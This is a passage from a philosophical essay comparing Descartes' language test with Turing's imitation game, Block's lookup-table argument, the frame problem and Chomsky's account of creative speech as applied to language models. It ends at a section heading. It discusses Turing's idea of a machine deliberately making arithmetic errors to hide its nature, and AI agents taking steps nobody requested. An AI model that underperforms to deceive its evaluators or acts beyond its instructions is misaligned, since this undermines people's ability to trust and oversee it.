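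Chomsky is right about this gap, but La Mettrie can answer a claim of impossibility without filling it. He says that asking whether matter can think, considering it only in itself, is like asking whether matter can tell the time. A lump of brass cannot, and studying the lump would never reveal that someone could make a clock from it. Similarly, what we know of matter in general does not let us rule out that some arrangement of it could converse. Descartes had argued only from the kinds of machine he could imagine, so La Mettrie could fairly reply that nobody had shown organised matter in general to be incapable of speech.

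Descartes also did not explain how an immaterial soul finds the right answer to a question about a brother. He called reason a universal instrument, which describes what reason can do but not how it does it. His position would be stronger only if he could show on other grounds that matter cannot think, and La Mettrie rejected his arguments for that claim.

This defence leaves the matter open, but La Mettrie concludes "boldly" that man is a machine, mainly because the state of the mind varies with the state of the body. Fever, opium, coffee, hunger and old age all affect how people think. Luzac replied that a musician also plays better on a good instrument, which does not make the musician part of the instrument. Descartes could say the same of the soul. He had compared it to the keeper of a set of fountains, and a keeper can do little if the pipes burst. La Mettrie's medical cases make it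 harder to believe in a soul that works independently of the body, but they do not rule out one that needs the body to act.

One of La Mettrie's examples even helps Descartes. He describes a patient who hears nothing but whose nerves of speech still work, and who "mechanically" recounts every dream that passes through his head. If this is accurate, a damaged body can produce a stream of words without responding to anybody, which is the kind of talk Descartes thought a machine could produce.

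### Heads that spoke

Some people doubted that a machine could even pronounce words. Riskin quotes the journalist Pierre Desfontaines, who admired the flute player but predicted in 1738 that machines would never speak, because nobody could discover everything the larynx, tongue and lips do. La Mettrie's prediction about artificial speech proved more accurate.

By 1783 a French canon named Mical had built a pair of talking heads, which made their sounds with artificial glottises set over stretched membranes. The heads took turns praising Louis XVI in four set phrases. The first said that the king gave peace to Europe, and the second replied that peace crowned him with glory. The anatomist Félix Vicq d'Azyr, reporting to the Academy of Sciences, called their speech a very imperfect imitation of the human voice.

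Mical composed both heads' lines in advance. The second head's line suits the first's, so a listener who knew nothing of the mechanism might have taken it for an answer. If a visitor had told the heads that war had broken out, they would still have produced the same lines celebrating the peace.

The audience noticed how little the heads could say. Arnaud cites an unnamed count in the *Journal de Paris* who observed that once people had heard four phrases, they wanted every word in the dictionary. He thought the machine was hard to follow because, like a parrot, it spoke without intention. Another writer, Montmignon, did not mind that it could not converse. He wanted such machines to preserve the correct pronunciation of French and imagined a keyboard of speech sounds that deaf people could play to talk to others.

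Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian engineer at the court in Vienna, spent about twenty years on a more flexible machine, which he described in a book in 1791. It had bellows for lungs, an ivory glottis, a leather vocal tract with a hinged tongue, a rubber mouth and two small pipes for nostrils. Levers and whistles helped produce sounds such as *s* and *z*. He first tried to make each sound separately and join them up, but the words came out wrong because each sound has to change to fit the sounds around it. Eventually the machine could say "Mama", "Papa" and, indistinctly, phrases such as "come with me to Paris".

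Kempelen was already famous for a mechanical Turk whose excellent chess was played by a person hidden inside. His speaking machine also needed a human operator, who worked the bellows and shaped the sounds by hand in plain view. Luzac's comparison of the body to an instrument and the soul to a musician fits this machine very well. Unlike Mical's heads, it could have taken part in a conversation if the operator listened to the questions and thought of the answers.

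## Turing's imitation game, 1950

Kempelen's speaking machine needed a person to choose its words. By 1949 the University of Manchester had an electronic computer that could follow long lists of stored instructions by itself, and newspapers were calling such machines "electronic brains". Alan Turing, a mathematician at the university, believed these machines might one day think. Geoffrey Jefferson, the university's professor of neurosurgery, disagreed and used Descartes to make his case.

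### A marked page

Jefferson (1949) paraphrased both of Descartes' tests in *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture he gave to surgeons in London that June. He kept the most important wording, that no automaton could "respond to the sense of all that could be said in its presence". Unlike Descartes, he thought the brain does our thinking, but he believed its mechanisms were too varied and flexible for a computer to match. He also demanded more than conversation, and would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it.

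*The Times* reported the lecture and asked Manchester for a reply. Turing answered that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field the human intellect normally covers. He added that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. He replied at length the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which introduced the imitation game.

Turing's copy of the lecture is now in the archive of King's College, Cambridge. Abramson found pencil lines beside two passages, and the archive's catalogue attributes the lines to Turing. One passage is the demand for a sonnet, which Turing quotes in his article. The other is the paraphrase of Descartes, where the line is heavy enough to leave a dent through five pages.

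Turing therefore very probably knew the language test when he wrote the article, although it never mentions Descartes. Abramson concludes that Descartes at least helped Turing form his idea and may have given him all of it. The stronger claim is doubtful because, as Gonçalves points out in *Can machines think?*, Turing had described an imitation test based on chess in 1948, a year before the lecture. In that 1948 work, Turing also called learning languages the most impressive thing a machine might do, but feared that it would need sense organs and the ability to move.

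By 1950 Turing had replaced chess with conversation as his example. Jefferson's page on Descartes may have prompted the change, but Gonçalves also credits the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. At a Manchester seminar in October 1949, when Turing was still using chess, Polanyi apparently objected that a machine can play it automatically because its rules can be specified. The pencil line shows that Descartes' argument caught Turing's attention, but not which of these influences changed his mind.

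### The two tests compared

Turing starts from a party game in which a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. This question replaces "Can machines think?", which he calls too meaningless to deserve discussion.

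Later in the article a man takes the woman's part, and most readers suppose the interrogator only has to tell a machine from a person. Gonçalves thinks imitating a gender mattered to Turing because it answered Jefferson, who had claimed that sex hormones produce behaviour no machine could show. Abramson sees ample evidence that gender plays no role in the computer version.

Descartes' observer meets a single creature that looks perfectly human, and can judge it by its actions as well as its speech. Turing's interrogator questions two hidden witnesses and so has a human's answers for comparison. Hiding the witnesses prevents appearance from deciding the matter, as Descartes' supposition of a perfect body does, but it also removes the action test. Turing says the witnesses may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they like, because the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.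 He thinks questions can introduce almost any field of human endeavour, but a machine that could talk about mending a roof without being able to mend one would not be at a disadvantage.

To pass Descartes' test, a machine must reply to everything at least as suitably as the dullest person would. Turing compares how well the machine plays the imitation game with how well people play it. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that both men were interested in ordinary minds rather than exceptional ones. He quotes Turing as reportedly saying in 1943 that he was after "just a *mediocre* brain", something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company.

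To pass as human in the game, a machine must also avoid being too good at arithmetic. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later writes that a machine would make mistakes on purpose because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it. Descartes did not consider a clock's superior timekeeping evidence of a mind, and in Turing's game superior skill counts against a machine that fails to hide it.

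Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a store of about 10^9 binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, not a pass mark. An interrogator who guessed would be right half the time, so at 70 per cent interrogators would still often detect the machine. In 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he predicted that no machine would pass his unrestricted test for at least 100 years. Five minutes also covers very little of Descartes' "everything", since an interrogator who asks one question every twenty seconds can ask only fifteen.

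Descartes took suitable speech as a sign of an immaterial soul, while Turing took success in the game as enough for thinking, whatever the machine was made of. González (2019) argues in *Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem* that Turing accepted Descartes' inference from language to mind and rejected only the claim that machines could never use language as we do. Turing also argued that people who believe thinking requires an immortal soul limit God's power if they deny that he could give one to a machine. Descartes would have found this hard to dispute, and a conversing machine with a soul would be consistent with his claim that speech is a sure sign of one.

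The two tests differ most in what failure shows. Descartes argues in the *Discourse* that something with the organs for speech or signs that cannot converse has no reason at all. Turing does not conclude from failure that a machine cannot think. He points out that a man pretending to be a computer would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, although he can certainly think. A machine might likewise lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do.

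Abramson cites Chomsky among those who hold that Descartes and Turing had different motives and that their tests are not comparable. Their motives did differ, since Descartes wanted to detect something he believed to exist, while Turing wanted to replace a question he thought was badly posed. But the tests could still be comparable if Turing also took conversation as evidence of something the interrogator could not observe.

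### Was Turing a behaviourist?

Abramson argues that Turing was not a behaviourist. Behaviourists hold that having a mind is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, so on their view Turing's test could not reveal anything hidden. Turing allows that a machine might think and still lose the game, so he cannot be defining thinking as winning it. He also takes seriously objections that a behaviourist would dismiss.

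One objection Turing considers is Jefferson's demand for real feeling. Turing replies that anyone who refuses to credit a machine with thought, however well it converses, should also doubt that other people think. In practice, he says, we avoid this doubt by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He does not argue that feelings are only behaviour. The doubt about other people is close to Cordemoy's problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland found an anticipation of the test in Cordemoy's book.

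Turing then imagines an oral examination to test whether a machine understands its own sonnet or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner suggests a winter's day instead. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine says that "a winter's day" means a typical one. These replies answer the sense of the questions, as Descartes required. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance", a phrase he thinks suits a machine with a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

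Abramson's main evidence is a further condition that he finds in several of Turing's writings and calls the epistemic-limitation condition. For a machine to think, its behaviour must be unpredictable even to someone who has its program. Turing developed the idea in reply to Ada Lovelace, who had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In 1951 Turing wrote that if a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would say the machine had originated it. He also wrote that it would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine", to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form its makers had already chosen.

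According to Abramson, Turing expected that any machine able to pass the test would also meet this condition. If so, the two tests have the same form, since both treat conversation as evidence of something hidden, a soul for Descartes and this unpredictability for Turing. This reading is a good answer to the charge of behaviourism, and it makes the tests more alike than Chomsky allows.

The condition is hard to state, because anyone with the program and enough time can work out the machine's next reply by following the instructions. Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can answer certain questions about every machine, such as whether it will ever answer "yes" to anything, doesn't make any single reply unpredictable. The condition must therefore mean either that there is no quicker way to predict the machine, or that people could read its program and still not understand it. On the second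 reading, whether a machine thinks depends partly on how clever its observers are. Turing saw this problem. He said in 1952 that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand", but he did not adopt the definition.

### One mechanism for every procedure

In 1936 Turing had also described the universal machine, which is a strong answer to premise 2, the claim that a machine needs a separate disposition of its organs for each response. A small example in his 1950 article helps explain it. A wheel with three positions clicks round one place every second unless a lever holds it, and a lamp lights at one of the positions. A short table can give the wheel's next position for each current position and lever setting. Anyone with the table can work out what the wheel will do without having the wheel.

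A machine can do this too if it has a store to hold the table and a mechanism that repeatedly looks up the present position and lever setting and records the next position. With a different machine's table in the store, the same mechanism will imitate that machine without any new parts. A universal machine can use such tables to imitate any machine that moves in distinct steps. Digital computers are universal if they have enough storage and time.

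A computer stores its instructions as numbers in the same memory as the numbers it works on. In one of Turing's examples, 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, where the final 17 stands for the operation. Other instructions make the machine repeat earlier ones, so a short list can control a very long computation. Turing compares this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning and can put up one notice in the hall instead of asking him each day.

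A computer can add, play chess and sort names without any change to its mechanism, so a defender of Descartes cannot dismiss everything it does as a single kind of action, as they could with Pascal's adding machine. Turing thought people expected machines to be inflexible because they had seen thousands of them, each "designed for a very limited purpose". Descartes had made the same generalisation from clocks and fountains, though Turing was not discussing him.

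A stored program is still an arrangement of physical parts, but those parts can do far more than Descartes supposed. Turing gives the capacity of the Manchester computer as about 165,000 binary digits, so it had 2^165,000 possible states, or about 10^50,000. A talking machine with one organ per response would have no room for the 10^36 cases, but 120 binary digits are enough to distinguish them.

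A machine that can distinguish the cases must still answer them well. If good replies followed no pattern, a program would have to list them all and would be impossibly large, so the universal machine helps only if a much shorter procedure can produce them. Turing believed there was one, but admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it. He estimated that sixty people might write the program in fifty years, and suggested that it would be quicker to write a simple program like a child's mind and teach it. The machine's basic rules would stay fixed, but lessons would change the other rules in its store, so it could acquire new dispositions.

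### The frame problem

Wheeler agrees that computers gave engineers something Descartes never considered, a mechanism for general-purpose reasoning. An early example was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, a program that planned how to get from its current situation to a goal by reducing the difference between them. But Wheeler denies that such machines answer Descartes, because they run into the frame problem. The problem is that when something changes, a reasoner has to find which of its many beliefs are relevant, and it cannot examine them all.

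He illustrates the problem with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot needs a power source that is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot blows up. An improved robot tries to check every side effect of its plan before acting, but there are too many, so it never acts. Most of the side effects are irrelevant, such as the change in the number of objects in the room. The robot needs to ignore these, but it cannot tell which they are without considering them. Rules of thumb about relevance do not solve the problem, because the robot needs further rules to find the right one.

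Specialised mechanisms avoid this difficulty. Wheeler describes Barbara Webb's robotic model of a female cricket, which finds a male by his song. Its circuits respond only to the rhythm of that song, so it does not have to sort through other sounds. But a general reasoner that chose among many such mechanisms would face the frame problem again. Wheeler concluded in 2008 that Descartes' challenge remained "essentially unanswered".

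For conversation, this verdict is now out of date. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, writes that people have achieved the goal of building a computer that can converse and answer questions, though he warns that its answers are not trustworthy. A language model can switch from grain prices to condolences when someone mentions a death. It does this by giving different weights to the earlier words in the conversation as it produces each new one, rather than by searching a list of beliefs for the relevant ones. Training has adjusted the model so that the important words usually count most.

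This result is particularly awkward for Wheeler because he counted mainstream neural networks among the general-purpose machines that face the frame problem. He named back-propagation, which adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, as one of their learning procedures. Developers also use it to train language models.

Part of Wheeler's objection still holds. People who type a question have already selected some of the relevant facts. A model told that a battery and a bomb are on the same wagon can easily infer that moving the wagon will move both, but Dennett's robot had to pick out the bomb from everything else in the room. Wheeler also asked how a mechanism could be so flexible, and developers still cannot explain in detail how a trained model finds what is relevant. Turing expected something like this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely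 ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

### A machine that stores every conversation

A judge who sees only typed replies cannot tell how a machine produces them. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this matters. He defined psychologism as the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent. His example of the unintelligent system is a lookup table for whole conversations.

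Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The machine's makers go through all of them and store every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. This lets it answer even "Why not?" correctly. It could defend a sonnet as well as Turing's imagined machine does, but it would only be matching and copying text, and its makers would have done all the thinking when they chose the conversations.

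The example is a good argument that suitable replies do not guarantee thought. Turing might have agreed, since he thought it was cheating for a machine's makers to build in a result they had already chosen. Abramson says that a machine with preprogrammed answers fails the epistemic-limitation condition, and that Block's paper can even be used to defend that condition. But Block's machine would still win the game, so it casts doubt on Turing's claim that winning is enough for thinking.

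*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine would have nothing to say once its hour was up, but its makers could have chosen a longer limit, and a judge who stayed within that limit would notice nothing wrong. The judge would have to learn how the machine worked to know that it was only copying.

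Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge makes ten remarks and has a trillion sensible choices each time, the machine needs a stored reply for each of (10^12)^10, or 10^120, possible sequences. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. With only a million choices each time, twenty remarks give the same total. Abramson notes that Stuart Shieber has argued on "mildly empirical grounds" that a machine that passes Turing's test will also meet a plausible version of Block's requirement about internal processing. A limit on storage is a ground of this kind.

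Descartes had reasoned similarly. Block's machine has a separate disposition for each response, as premise 2 says a machine must, and people who object to its size rely on premise 3. Descartes thought such a machine only morally impossible, but he still treated speech as a sure sign of reason. Block's example is a serious problem for anyone who defines thinking as conversing well. It is a much weaker reason for a judge to distrust a real machine that converses well, because that machine cannot be working from a complete list.

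A real machine with an incomplete list of replies might still fool a judge for five minutes by storing many common exchanges and covering the gaps with crude rules. Rapaport distinguishes ordinary people having a friendly conversation from experts who probe for weaknesses, and the experts would be much more likely to catch such a machine. Language models can also repeat memorised text, but none could hold a complete list. Llama 2, for example, is far too small to store 10^120 replies, so it has to produce most of its text by some more compact procedure. We cannot tell from its size alone whether that procedure is thinking.

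## Chomsky's account of ordinary speech, 1966 to now

Chomsky was more interested in how people converse than in Turing's question of whether a machine could, and he thought the psychology of the 1950s described conversation badly. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner had tried to explain speech mainly by the stimuli acting on a speaker and the rewards that earlier remarks had brought. Skinner was applying to people much the same explanation that Descartes had given for a magpie's greeting.

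Chomsky (1959) attacked Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* in a review. If someone looks at a red chair and says "red", Skinner can say that the chair's colour controlled the remark. If the person says "chair" instead, Skinner can cite another property of the object. But nobody can identify the controlling stimulus until the person has spoken, so the theory predicts nothing. Chomsky wrote that such stimuli are "driven back into the organism".

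### From a test to a description

Chomsky's *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966) traced the same point back to Descartes. McGilvray writes in *Introduction to the third edition* that Chomsky prepared an early version for a lecture at Princeton in 1964 but gave a more general talk instead, perhaps because the material was too hard for the audience.

Descartes had used conversation to detect minds, but Chomsky assumed that people have minds and asked what a theory of their language has to explain. His answer was what he called the creative aspect of language use, the fact that ordinary speech is unbounded, free of control by stimuli, and yet appropriate. In 1964 he had already called this "the central fact" for any significant linguistic theory.

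Chomsky thought other scholars had mostly avoided the problem of explaining ordinary speech. In Superphysics' paraphrase of his 1966 book, the linguist Leonard Bloomfield saw that the possible combinations of words are practically infinite, so no list could account for speech. But Bloomfield added only that speakers form new utterances by analogy with ones they have heard. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle complained that the Cartesians should have looked for criteria of intelligent behaviour instead of trying to explain it. Chomsky replied that Cordemoy's experiments had already supplied such criteria, and that the behaviour still needed explaining.

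Chomsky did not adopt Descartes' immaterial soul, but in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory* (1965), an extract from the unfinished book, he denied that the argument for it was absurd. Descartes added a further principle when he found that contact between bits of matter could not explain speech, just as his opponents later added a force that acts at a distance when they found that contact could not explain gravity. The two arguments have the same form, but Newton gave a law that predicts where a planet will be, whereas Descartes offered no comparable account of what a person will say.

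### Three features of ordinary talk

Speech is unbounded in the sense that no list contains everything a person can say. "The ferryman painted his boat green to annoy the miller" is easy to understand, though probably nobody has said it before. Chomsky's claim is about what people are able to say, so their use of many stock phrases doesn't contradict it.

Ordinary speech is free of control by stimuli because neither the speaker's surroundings nor the state of their body determines what they will say. Two equally cold travellers may stand at the same empty landing, one cursing the ferryman and the other talking about his sister's wedding. Carchidi says that circumstances elicit remarks but do not cause them.

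Speech is appropriate when it fits the situation and other people recognise that it does. If a traveller says "We should have brought sandwiches" during a long wait, the remark suits the situation, but the wait did not force him to make it. Chomsky says that the hearers might have reacted in similar ways. Nobody has defined appropriateness much more exactly than this, and Chomsky calls it a "much more obscure" relation than control by a stimulus.

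It is easy to produce one or two of these features without the others. A device that strings words together at random never runs out of new strings, and its surroundings don't control them, but they are nonsense. A speaking calculator with enough memory could give the right answer to an endless variety of sums, but the keys pressed determine every word. A man who says "Well, you never know" whenever he feels like it will often say something appropriate, but he never says anything new. The combination is harder to explain because the less a situation determines someone's words, the more likely they seem to be irrelevant to it. Carchidi quotes the philosopher John Collins, who says it is as if the speaker "has harnessed randomness".

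Two of the features come fairly directly from the *Discourse*, where replying to everything makes speech unbounded and replying to the sense makes it appropriate. Freedom from stimuli is more of an interpretation. It fits Descartes' example of a machine that cries out when touched, and his later refusal to count expressions of passion, but he never says that a remark must not cause the reply to it. The machine of 1637 fails because it has too few suitable replies, and it would fail even if nobody knew what triggered them.

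### Endless sentences from a few rules

Neither Descartes nor the Port-Royal grammarians could explain how a finite brain produces an endless variety of sentences. Computability theory, which Turing and others developed in the 1930s, made this much less mysterious by showing how a finite set of rules can produce unlimited results.

For example, a grammar might contain a hundred simple sentences, such as "the ferry is late", ten names, five verbs such as "says" and "doubts", and one rule, which puts a name, a verb and "that" in front of any sentence to make a longer one. Using the rule once gives 10 × 5 × 100, or 5,000 sentences, including "Anna doubts that the ferry is late". Using it five times gives 50^5 × 100, or about 31 billion. The rule and the lists would fit on a page or two, but because the rule can apply to its own results, there is no limit to the number of sentences they can produce.

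Chomsky's generative grammar is a much richer system of such rules, which connects the sound of each sentence with its meaning. He holds that every speaker has internalised a grammar of this kind.

But the rules do not determine which sentence a person uses. They allow "Anna doubts that the ferry is late" whether or not the ferry is late or anyone has asked about Anna. Chomsky therefore split Descartes' problem in two. Linguists can study competence, the system of rules that makes speech possible. Performance includes why a person says one thing and not another at a particular moment, and in 2017 he wrote that this "remains a mystery". He suspects that it may always be one because human intelligence, like any other biological capacity, has limits.

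The split is a sensible way to make progress on part of the problem, but it isn't evidence that the other part has no solution. Linguists set aside the question of why people say what they do because they had no promising theory of it, and someone might still find one.

### The historians' objections

Chomsky also claimed Descartes as a forerunner of his theory of grammar, through the Port-Royal grammar of Arnauld and Lancelot. They had analysed the sentence *Dieu invisible a créé le monde visible* (invisible God created the visible world) into three judgements: that God is invisible, that he created the world, and that the world is visible. Chomsky saw this as an early version of his distinction between the surface of a sentence and the deep structure that determines its meaning. He argued that the Port-Royal grammar had developed partly from Descartes' philosophy of mind.

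Historians of linguistics reacted badly. Camiel Hamans and Pieter Seuren review the dispute in a chapter of Kibbee's *Chomskyan (R)evolutions* (2010). In 1969, Jan Miel, Vivian Salmon and Robin Lakoff each pointed out that the idea of a universal grammar was much older than Descartes or Port-Royal, and Salmon traced it to the early Middle Ages. George Lakoff summarised Robin Lakoff's findings in a 1973 letter to The New York Review of Books. Lancelot had said in his Latin grammar that he owed his best ideas to the Spanish scholar Sanctius, whose main work came out before Descartes was born. George Lakoff concluded that the supposedly Cartesian linguistics had nothing to do with Descartes.

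Hans Aarsleff made the harshest attack in 1970. He argued that John Locke, whom Chomsky had cast as an opponent of this tradition, influenced the eighteenth-century grammarians far more than Descartes did, mainly through the French philosopher Condillac. He also accused Chomsky of selective quotation. To present the grammarian Du Marsais as a Cartesian, Chomsky had cited a passage from a memorial article by D'Alembert but left out the one just before it, which described Du Marsais as an opponent of Cartesian ideas.

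Chomsky mostly declined to answer the historians. In a 1995 letter to his biographer, Robert Barsky, he said that his book had emphasised the Renaissance and earlier origins of universal grammar, and that Aarsleff himself had once treated it as purely Cartesian. The 1965 extract partly supports him, since it says the tradition developed only "in part" from Cartesian philosophy and mentions earlier grammatical work. Harry Bracken, a philosopher who defended Chomsky, claimed that Aarsleff was really protecting liberalism from a political threat. Hamans and Seuren reasonably object that this does not answer a charge about sources. They are not neutral either, since they conclude that the history supports generative semantics, a school Chomsky opposed.

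Chomsky's critics have the better case on the history of grammar, but this matters little for the language test. Even if Sanctius and Locke had inspired the whole Port-Royal grammar, what Descartes wrote about machines would be the same. Chomsky admits at the start of his chapter *Creative aspect of language use* that Descartes made "only scant reference to language". His reading of the few relevant passages is mostly sound, apart from the stronger claim that speech must be uncaused.

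### Are people free of causes?

*On the reception and revivification of Cartesian linguistics* describes renewed interest in the book since about 2000. In an October 2024 article, Carchidi applies the book's three features of ordinary speech to language models. He was answering researchers such as Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that the models are theories of human language and refute Chomsky's approach. Carchidi accepts the simpler reply that a machine may converse well without showing how people do it, but he also argues that the models lack all three features in the sense that matters.

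He says that stimuli control what a model produces. Given some text, it will produce a likely continuation, and it cannot decide to stay silent or work in some other way unless its instructions provide for this. A program may output the second or third most likely token instead of the first, but he does not count random selection as freedom. In *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025), he compares this to a cockroach fleeing a puff of air. The air makes the cockroach run, even if the direction it takes is random.

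The prompt influences a model's reply but does not determine it. Two models with different training will answer the same question differently, and one model may answer it differently on two occasions. With only two acceptable tokens at each of a hundred steps, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, possible replies. We can predict that the reply will probably be relevant, as we can with a polite stranger's reply.

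The prompt, the model's billions of numbers and some random choices together produce the reply. If Carchidi counts the numbers as stimuli, he moves the stimuli inside the organism, as Chomsky accused Skinner of doing. If he says instead that all these causes determine the reply, he has to explain why the same is not true of people, whose brains might determine what they say.

Carchidi gives two answers to this possibility. The first is that calling a brain state a "stimulus" makes the word meaningless. That is true, but a brain state could cause a remark without being a stimulus. The second is that physical causes explain only how a speaker combines the elements of language, not what the remark means. This may be a real gap in what we can explain, but it does not show that the remark had no sufficient cause, just as digestion had causes before anyone understood it.

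Chomsky's argument against Skinner shows that we cannot predict people's remarks from their surroundings, but not that the remarks are uncaused. Nor does their being appropriate show this, since a reply that fits the question seems to need a more elaborate cause than a random one, if it has a cause at all. People often feel that they could have said something else. Carchidi draws on this feeling when he says that circumstances incline people and impel machines, but a speaker who feels free may be unaware of the causes.

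So freedom from stimuli, the first feature, does not separate people from language models as clearly as Chomsky needs. A model has at least some of this freedom if it means only that the surroundings do not determine the words. Nobody has established that people have it in the stronger sense, in which their words have no sufficient cause at all.

### Strings of words and thoughts

Carchidi accepts that models are unbounded in a weak sense, because they can keep producing new combinations of words. He cites McCoy and colleagues, who found new sentence structures even in the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. But he thinks Descartes and Chomsky meant a stronger sense, in which a speaker has an endless supply of thoughts and uses words to express them.

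He is right that Descartes was not interested in strings of words for their own sake. But the strong kind of unboundedness is hard to check for, because an observer cannot see the thoughts behind the words. If speech counts as unbounded only when it expresses real thoughts, we must already know whether the speaker thinks, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

Carchidi therefore offers indirect evidence, mostly about grammar. Dentella and colleagues asked three models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that they did only slightly better than chance and kept changing their answers. Hu and colleagues replied that the models and the people in this experiment had done different tasks. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on artificial languages that break rules shared by all human languages. The model learned them, though less efficiently than natural languages. Carchidi takes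 this as a sign that models lack human linguistic competence, since people can treat such a language only as a puzzle.

These are fair reasons to doubt that a model is a good theory of how people learn to speak, but they have less to do with whether it thinks. A visitor from another planet might also learn languages that we cannot, and we would hardly conclude that the visitor did not think. The experiments also used models that are now old.

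The same goes for hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently, which Carchidi sees as a failure to pair words with meanings. It may sometimes be that, but Descartes counted the speech of the mad as speech, and a madman who says he is made of glass does the same thing. An answer that addresses the question, even if false, is better evidence of understanding than a true answer to a different question.

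### Replies trained to please

A chatbot's replies usually suit the question, so Carchidi has to show that they are not appropriate in the way human speech is. He attributes their fit to further training on people's judgements, which steers a model towards answers that users find helpful and acceptable. He calls the result functional appropriateness, because it serves somebody's goal. On his account, human speech can be appropriate without serving any particular need. He adds that developers would not need this training if the original model could already use language appropriately.

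Ordinary speech can serve no purpose, but it often does serve one. The traveller who asks whether the ferry is running wants to cross the river, and the man who tells him about the miller's boat is being useful. If usefulness disqualified their conversation, very little ordinary speech would qualify. Carchidi's point must be that people are not limited to useful talk, while a model produces even its idle chat because training has rewarded such replies.

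This is true of the model's history, but such a history does not obviously undermine the result. Parents correct children who say rude or irrelevant things, and an employer may train a shop assistant to please customers. When the shop assistant then answers an odd question about a kettle, we judge her answer by whether it fits the question. Praise and correction explain why she tries to be helpful, but not how she found that answer.

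Carchidi also argues that the replies are merely functional because stimuli cause them. This argument relies on his first step, so it cannot be stronger than that step.

Mark Baker, a follower of Chomsky, argued in 2007 that judging what is appropriate to say depends on meaning and requires abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which seemed to be beyond computation. He thought this would explain why no program had reproduced the creative aspect of language use. Training language models to please their users has since enabled them to find suitable replies on almost any subject. A computer can therefore often make the selection that Chomsky's grammars left out, though this does not solve his mystery about people.

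### Models that start things

In the 2024 article, Carchidi wrote that a model will not "initiate its own conversations" without instructions. This was a fair description of most chatbots at the time, which waited for a user to type something. The 2025 restatement omits the claim.

By 2026 developers were also running language models as agents. In an agent, a program uses other software to carry out the actions the model chooses, gives the model the results as new text, and lets it choose again. An agent can work on a task for a long time without further prompting, and some have taken steps that nobody requested. Suppose someone tells an agent to arrange a river crossing and goes to bed. If the agent finds that the ferry has stopped running, it might write to the miller about his boat and answer his questions about the luggage, and the miller would say that the agent had started the conversation.

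Carchidi could point to his qualification about instructions, since the agent received a first instruction and each new piece of text then triggered its next step. But if an employer tells a clerk on Monday to sort out the accounts and she writes to a supplier on Thursday, we say that she started that conversation, even though she was following instructions. Instructions alone should therefore not stop us from saying the same of the agent. To distinguish the two, Carchidi would have to say that the clerk was free in a way the agent was not, which returns to the disputed question about causes.

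The unrequested steps do not prove that the agents are free, because an agent may misread an instruction or repeat a habit from its training where it does not belong, as the *Sphex* wasp repeats her inspection. Agents refute the narrow claim that models only wait for someone to address them, but they do not settle the broader claim about control. Descartes did not need the narrow claim, since he asked whether a machine could reply to what people say, and someone who never spoke first could still pass.

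### Could anything built pass?

Carchidi says he does not rule out machines in principle. In 2024 he wrote that the basis of creative speech might be reproducible in silicon, and he imagined a machine that, once built, would act without the prompts and repairs that language models need. He thought a different design, with separate modules for different jobs, might achieve unboundedness and freedom from stimuli, though he was less sure about appropriateness.

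Other passages make this hard to believe. He says that looking for creative speech in any invention that people must set up and direct is "nearly self-defeating". He also doubts that computation could ever direct itself beyond the limits of its input. In the 2025 essay he goes further and says that speech that is appropriate but neither determined nor random seems to be beyond computation.

If that last claim is why language models fail, then every computer program fails, however well it talks and however long it works alone. A listener would learn no more from the conversation than from asking whether the speaker was a computer. Descartes' observer, by contrast, was supposed to find out from the conversation whether he had met a machine.

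Carchidi could keep the three features as a real test by saying what an autonomous machine would have to do to pass it. It might have to choose its own subjects, drop them when something more important came up, and say things that served neither its users nor its task. An observer could check all of that, and a machine might do it. But the machine's behaviour would still have causes, and Carchidi would have to either accept it as a creative speaker or admit that behaviour was never the criterion.

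## Language models put to Descartes' two tests

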